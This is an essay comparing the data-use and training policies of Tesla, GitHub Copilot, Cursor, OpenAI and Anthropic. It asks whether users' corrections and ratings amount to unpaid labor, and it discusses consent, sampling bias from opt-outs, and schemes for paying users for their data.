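Tesla asks owners for permission before collecting camera footage. According to its privacy notice, updated in February 2026, the setting is under Software > Data Sharing, with separate settings for the cabin camera and for up to a minute of sound. Tesla collects other vehicle data, such as speed and braking, by default. An owner who objects has to ask Tesla to disconnect the car, which the company warns may reduce the car's functionality, seriously damage it or stop it from working. The notice doesn't mention the reasons that drivers must now give after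 a takeover, so an owner can't tell whether the sharing setting covers them.

GitHub's new training policy for individual Copilot plans took effect on April 24, 2026, and users can opt out under "Privacy" in their settings. The data include users' reactions to suggestions, the code around the cursor, comments, file names and how they move around a project. GitHub doesn't train on private code that is merely stored on its site, but it may train on whatever Copilot processes while someone works on that code. According to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), the company may also share the data with affiliates such as Microsoft, and a user's opt-out applies to them too.

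Cursor has a single switch, Privacy Mode. Under Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company may train on code, prompts and editor actions when the switch is off, but not when it is on. ConductAtlas, an outside archive of company policies, dates the latest version it holds to September 3, 2026, in its *Cursor Data Use Privacy Overview*. Cursor's *Privacy and data* states that Privacy Mode is on by default for teams, but doesn't give the default for individuals. In ConductAtlas' *Cursor Privacy Policy*, a machine-written summary of a separate document adds that Cursor trains on what users type only if they explicitly agree or a security review flags it. It's unclear whether leaving Privacy Mode off counts as explicit agreement.

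The ChatGPT switch that allows OpenAI to train on users' data is called "Improve the model for everyone". As of November 2026, it was on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a separate switch for the files and other context it works with, and turning off the ChatGPT switch doesn't affect it. OpenAI may train on sessions in a program for sensitive security work even if the user has opted out.

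Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until October 8, 2025 to allow or refuse training on their chats and coding sessions. After that date, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. They can change their choice in their privacy settings. The latest version of Anthropic's privacy policy took effect on July 8, 2026, according to *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

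A rating can override an opt-out at OpenAI, and Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training?* likewise lists the thumbs buttons as a separate way for conversations to enter training. At Anthropic this applies to business customers too, unless the account owner removes the buttons. If a lawyer clicks thumbs-down because of one clumsy sentence, Anthropic may store and train on the entire conversation, including anything the lawyer typed earlier about a client. Removing the user's and the customer's IDs doesn't make the conversation anonymous if the text itself identifies somebody.

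Other ratings have no such effect. Anthropic's coding agent sometimes displays the question "How is Claude doing this session?" Anthropic's *Data usage* states that the company records only the rating and can't use it for training. Few users are likely to know that the two ways of rating the same product differ in this respect.

People who change their minds can withdraw only part of what they gave. When a user opts out, GitHub stops collecting data and OpenAI stops training on new conversations. Anthropic also excludes earlier chats from future training, but its *How long do you store my data?* says they remain in models it has already trained. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company erases a deleted conversation within 30 days unless it needs the conversation for legal or safety reasons or has already removed the user's identity from it for training.

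| Company and date of terms | Training on individuals' data | Business customers | How long the company keeps data | Effect of a rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, February 2026 | Camera clips only if the owner agrees | No exemption given | No fixed period | Not mentioned |
| GitHub Copilot, April 2026 | On by default | Exempt | No period given | Follows the user's setting |
| Cursor, September 2026 | Depends on Privacy Mode | Off by default for teams | No period given | Not mentioned |
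| OpenAI, May and November 2026 | On by default | Off by default | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | Allows training despite an opt-out |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | User must choose | Off by default | Five years if training is on, otherwise 30 days | Allows training; kept for five years |

### Are corrections work?

Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018), in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, argue that when companies treat data as free, they neglect users' role in creating it. In their view, this gives users less incentive to contribute and distributes the gains unequally. *Data Leverage* (2020) contrasts the idea of data as labor with the more common idea of data as "exhaust" that people give off while using a product. It also cites scholars who compare generating data to housework, which people undervalue because they don't see it.

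Other writers start from the tasks that companies transfer to customers. Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi coined the word heteromation for computer systems that depend on people doing unpaid or poorly paid work for somebody else's profit. At a self-checkout, for example, the shopper does part of what a cashier used to do. *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses a similar term, "consumer work", and its examples include players who test unfinished video games.

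Electrek argues that Tesla shouldn't turn Full Self-Driving subscribers, who pay up to $99 a month, into unpaid quality testers without a straightforward way to decline. The comparison with paid work is fair up to a point. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes workers who check the outputs of AI systems, usually for piece rates. Flagging a bad answer counts as labor when a hired worker does it, so it seems odd to count the same judgment as nothing when a subscriber makes it.

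The opposing argument is that most corrections are a by-product of ordinary use. A programmer who dislikes a suggestion keeps typing whether or not anyone records it, and a driver brakes to avoid a crash. Axios' *What Tesla knows about you* (2019) quotes Elon Musk telling analysts, "Every time the customers drive the car, they're training the systems to be better." Both sides can cite this remark, because customers are training the system but doing so on trips they wanted to make.

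One way to judge the dispute is to count only the work that users would not otherwise have done. Suppose a driver takes over five times a day and spends four seconds each time answering Tesla's question. That takes about two hours a year, worth $40 at $20 an hour, while the subscription costs up to $1,188 a year. Electrek reports that FSD has nearly half a million subscribers and brings in $546 million a year. If they all answered like this driver, their time would be worth about $20 million, a meaningful sum but under 4% of the revenue.

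The result changes completely if supervision also counts, because an hour a day at the same wage is worth $7,300 a year. But someone driving by hand would also have to watch the road for that hour, so only the extra strain of watching the software could count as work for Tesla. Some drivers find supervision more tiring than driving and others find it less tiring, so that amount could be positive or negative.

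Supporters of data as labor can reply that pay should depend on what the data are worth, not on the effort of producing them. An actor who loves acting still gets paid. The data clearly have some commercial value. PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026), an analyst's note on SpaceX's deal for Cursor, lists the company's "data flywheel" and the model it trained on user data among the things SpaceX is paying for, though it doesn't price them separately.

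Even with such a price, each person's share would be difficult to work out. If a million users' corrections are worth $10 million together, the average is $10 each. Yet any one user could leave without noticeably affecting the model, so a company bargaining with that user alone has little reason to offer even $10.

Companies also say that users receive a better product in return, which is partly true. Electrek's writer had reported particular intersections through the car and saw it handle some of them better after later updates. But these improvements aren't payment for anyone's contribution, because people who share nothing get the same updates. GitHub likewise promises that users who opt out can still take full advantage of Copilot.

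The argument that users provide data in exchange for a free service has a similar weakness. It fits ChatGPT's free plan well, but OpenAI also trains on data from paying Plus and Pro subscribers by default. It exempts business customers by default, while individual Pro subscribers have to opt out.

"Labor" therefore describes answering a compulsory question after a takeover much better than it describes rejecting a line of code. The answer is explicit feedback, which takes extra effort at the company's request. Implicit feedback, such as the rejection, usually takes no extra effort, though that doesn't settle whether the company should share what it earns from that feedback.

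### Consent, and people who were never asked

Payment does not establish consent, so calling corrections unpaid wrongly suggests that paying for them would solve the problem. Users can also consent without pay, as a Tesla owner does by turning on sharing to help improve the software.

For users in the United Kingdom and the European Economic Area, GitHub's legal basis for developing AI is its "legitimate interest", which doesn't require their consent. A British programmer on Copilot's default settings can object or opt out, but may never have opened the relevant page. Even if GitHub paid them a small amount, not opting out wouldn't amount to consent.

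Clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is better evidence of consent, provided that people know what they are submitting. A ChatGPT feedback form shown in OpenAI's help pages warns that the company may train on the current chat. This warning is much more useful than one in a privacy policy published months earlier, because the user reads it just before deciding.

Sometimes one person consents on behalf of others. Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program* describes how a business can volunteer its coding sessions for training. An administrator enrolls the whole organization, and Anthropic informs the members but doesn't ask each of them for consent. This may be reasonable for code that belongs to the employer, but it is harder to justify if the sessions are also used to study how individual employees reacted to suggestions.

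The driver's consent doesn't cover pedestrians, and paying the driver wouldn't change that. Tesla has a privacy notice for people who see its marked test cars, but a customer's car looks like any other. The notice also only informs people, and someone crossing the road still can't refuse to take part.

Badly designed payment could increase the risk to other people. If Tesla paid per takeover, some drivers would take over unnecessarily. If it paid per mile driven with FSD, they would have a reason to leave the system on in heavy rain. Safety rules and liability protect pedestrians better than any contract between the driver and the carmaker could. They also better protect people whose medical records are in a database that an agent programmed, because those people aren't party to the programmer's terms of use.

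### Whose corrections are left

Opt-outs and exemptions protect users, but they change the data. Suppose businesses account for 60% of a coding assistant's use and individuals for 40%. Most individuals prefer long suggestions, while most business users prefer short ones that are easier to review.

| | Share of use | Prefer long suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 40% | 70% |
| Businesses | 60% | 20% |
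| Everyone | 100% | 40% |
| Training data (individuals only) | | 70% |

A developer who trains on this record will make suggestions longer, although most users want them shorter. Weighting can't correct this because there are no business records to weight. The same problem arises with suggestions that a filter always hides.

Opt-outs among individuals cause a milder version of the problem. If a fifth of individual users are security specialists, and half of them opt out compared with a tenth of everyone else, the specialists' share of the data falls from 20% to 12%. The developer could give the remaining specialists' data more weight, but this works only if it knows who they are and they behave like those who opted out. Both conditions are doubtful, since the most cautious specialists are probably the first to opt out.

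The exception for ratings distorts the data further. OpenAI can still train on conversations rated by users who have opted out of training, so its data includes their strongest reactions but not their ordinary use.

An institution can remove many users from the training data at once. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* (2026) bars staff from using personal Copilot plans on university code unless they have turned training off and obtained written approval. If other universities do the same, GitHub's training data will lack much of the code that researchers write but still include their students' personal projects.

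No published study appears to have measured how much these exclusions change a model, and the five companies don't disclose in their terms how many people opt out. The closest evidence comes from GitHub, which added data from Microsoft employees and reports "meaningful improvements", including higher acceptance rates in several languages. This suggests that professional programmers' data helped, but GitHub gives no figures and doesn't compare their data with an equal amount from anyone else. Tencent's results are more reassuring because its model improved for outside customers as well as for its own programmers.

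A company could test this fairly easily by training one model on individuals' data and another on the same amount of data from a mixture that includes volunteer businesses, then trying both with business customers who agree to it. The test should measure bugs and security flaws as well as acceptance, because individuals and businesses may differ in how carefully they check.

### Credits, panels and bargaining

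Some companies already pay for data in kind. OpenAI gives eligible businesses free daily use of its models if they share the traffic from their own software, according to its *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*. They get up to 1 million tokens a day on larger models and 10 million on smaller ones, or a quarter of that if they are in the lower usage tiers. At a hypothetical price of $5 per million tokens, a million free tokens a day would be worth about $150 a month. OpenAI also runs up to seven free evaluations a week for customers who share the results.

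OpenAI's credits go to the business, which has to confirm that it has permission to share the data. If its product is a chatbot for a travel agency, the people who typed the questions and complained about the answers get nothing unless the agency passes the savings on. OpenAI also pays for traffic in general, so careful corrections earn no more than small talk with the same number of tokens.

In June 2025, Anthropic offered organizations in its Development Partner Program a 30% discount through July 31. The program's current description doesn't mention a discount. These offers show that developers will sometimes pay for data from businesses that they could not otherwise train on. Neither company has published a comparison that would show whether payment improved the data.

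Paying individuals for each correction conflicts with privacy. Tesla's clips have no link to the driver, and Anthropic detaches ratings from the user's ID. To work out whom to pay, either company would have to keep a record that it now promises not to use. A flat discount for anyone who turns on sharing would avoid this, but it would attract the customers who care most about price, and they may not be typical.

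Paid panels are more promising for measurement. A company could audit 1,000 randomly chosen conversations for $2,000 by paying users $2 per conversation to judge their own. Fewer users should ignore the request if they are paid. But if only annoyed users accepted, the selection bias would return, so the company should report how many people declined.

Payment doesn't guarantee attention, since the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment let most of the dangerous commands through. GitHub got useful data from internal volunteers, but this may be due more to its strict selection of sessions than to the volunteers being employees.

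A company can easily do without any single user, and collective bargaining addresses that weakness. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) proposes it for people who produce information, and Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues suggest a "data labor movement". The evidence that it works comes from employees. As *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) recounts, the Writers Guild of America won an agreement in 2023 that barred studios from requiring writers to use AI and from using AI-generated text to reduce writers' pay. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA won rules on consent and payment for digital replicas of its members.

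Those unions could strike, and they had an employer to negotiate with. Even so, *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) reports that the writers' agreement left open whether studios may train models on the writers' work, which is the issue closest to what users of AI products would be bargaining over. The same work cites a European study in which 20% of services-sector unions reported a collective agreement that addressed AI, so bargaining over AI is still uncommon even where unions exist.

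Users could instead put pressure on a company by withholding their data together or giving it to a competitor, both of which *Data Leverage* discusses. Withholding is easy where there is an opt-out switch, but only a very large boycott would hurt a company with millions of users. If a random half of them withheld their data, the margin of error on an approval rate would grow by only about 41%. A small group whose data are hard to replace, such as programmers who maintain old banking software, might have more influence.

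Where owners have a right to their car's data, Tesla lets them send it to another company, but that company may not use it to develop a product that competes with Tesla's.
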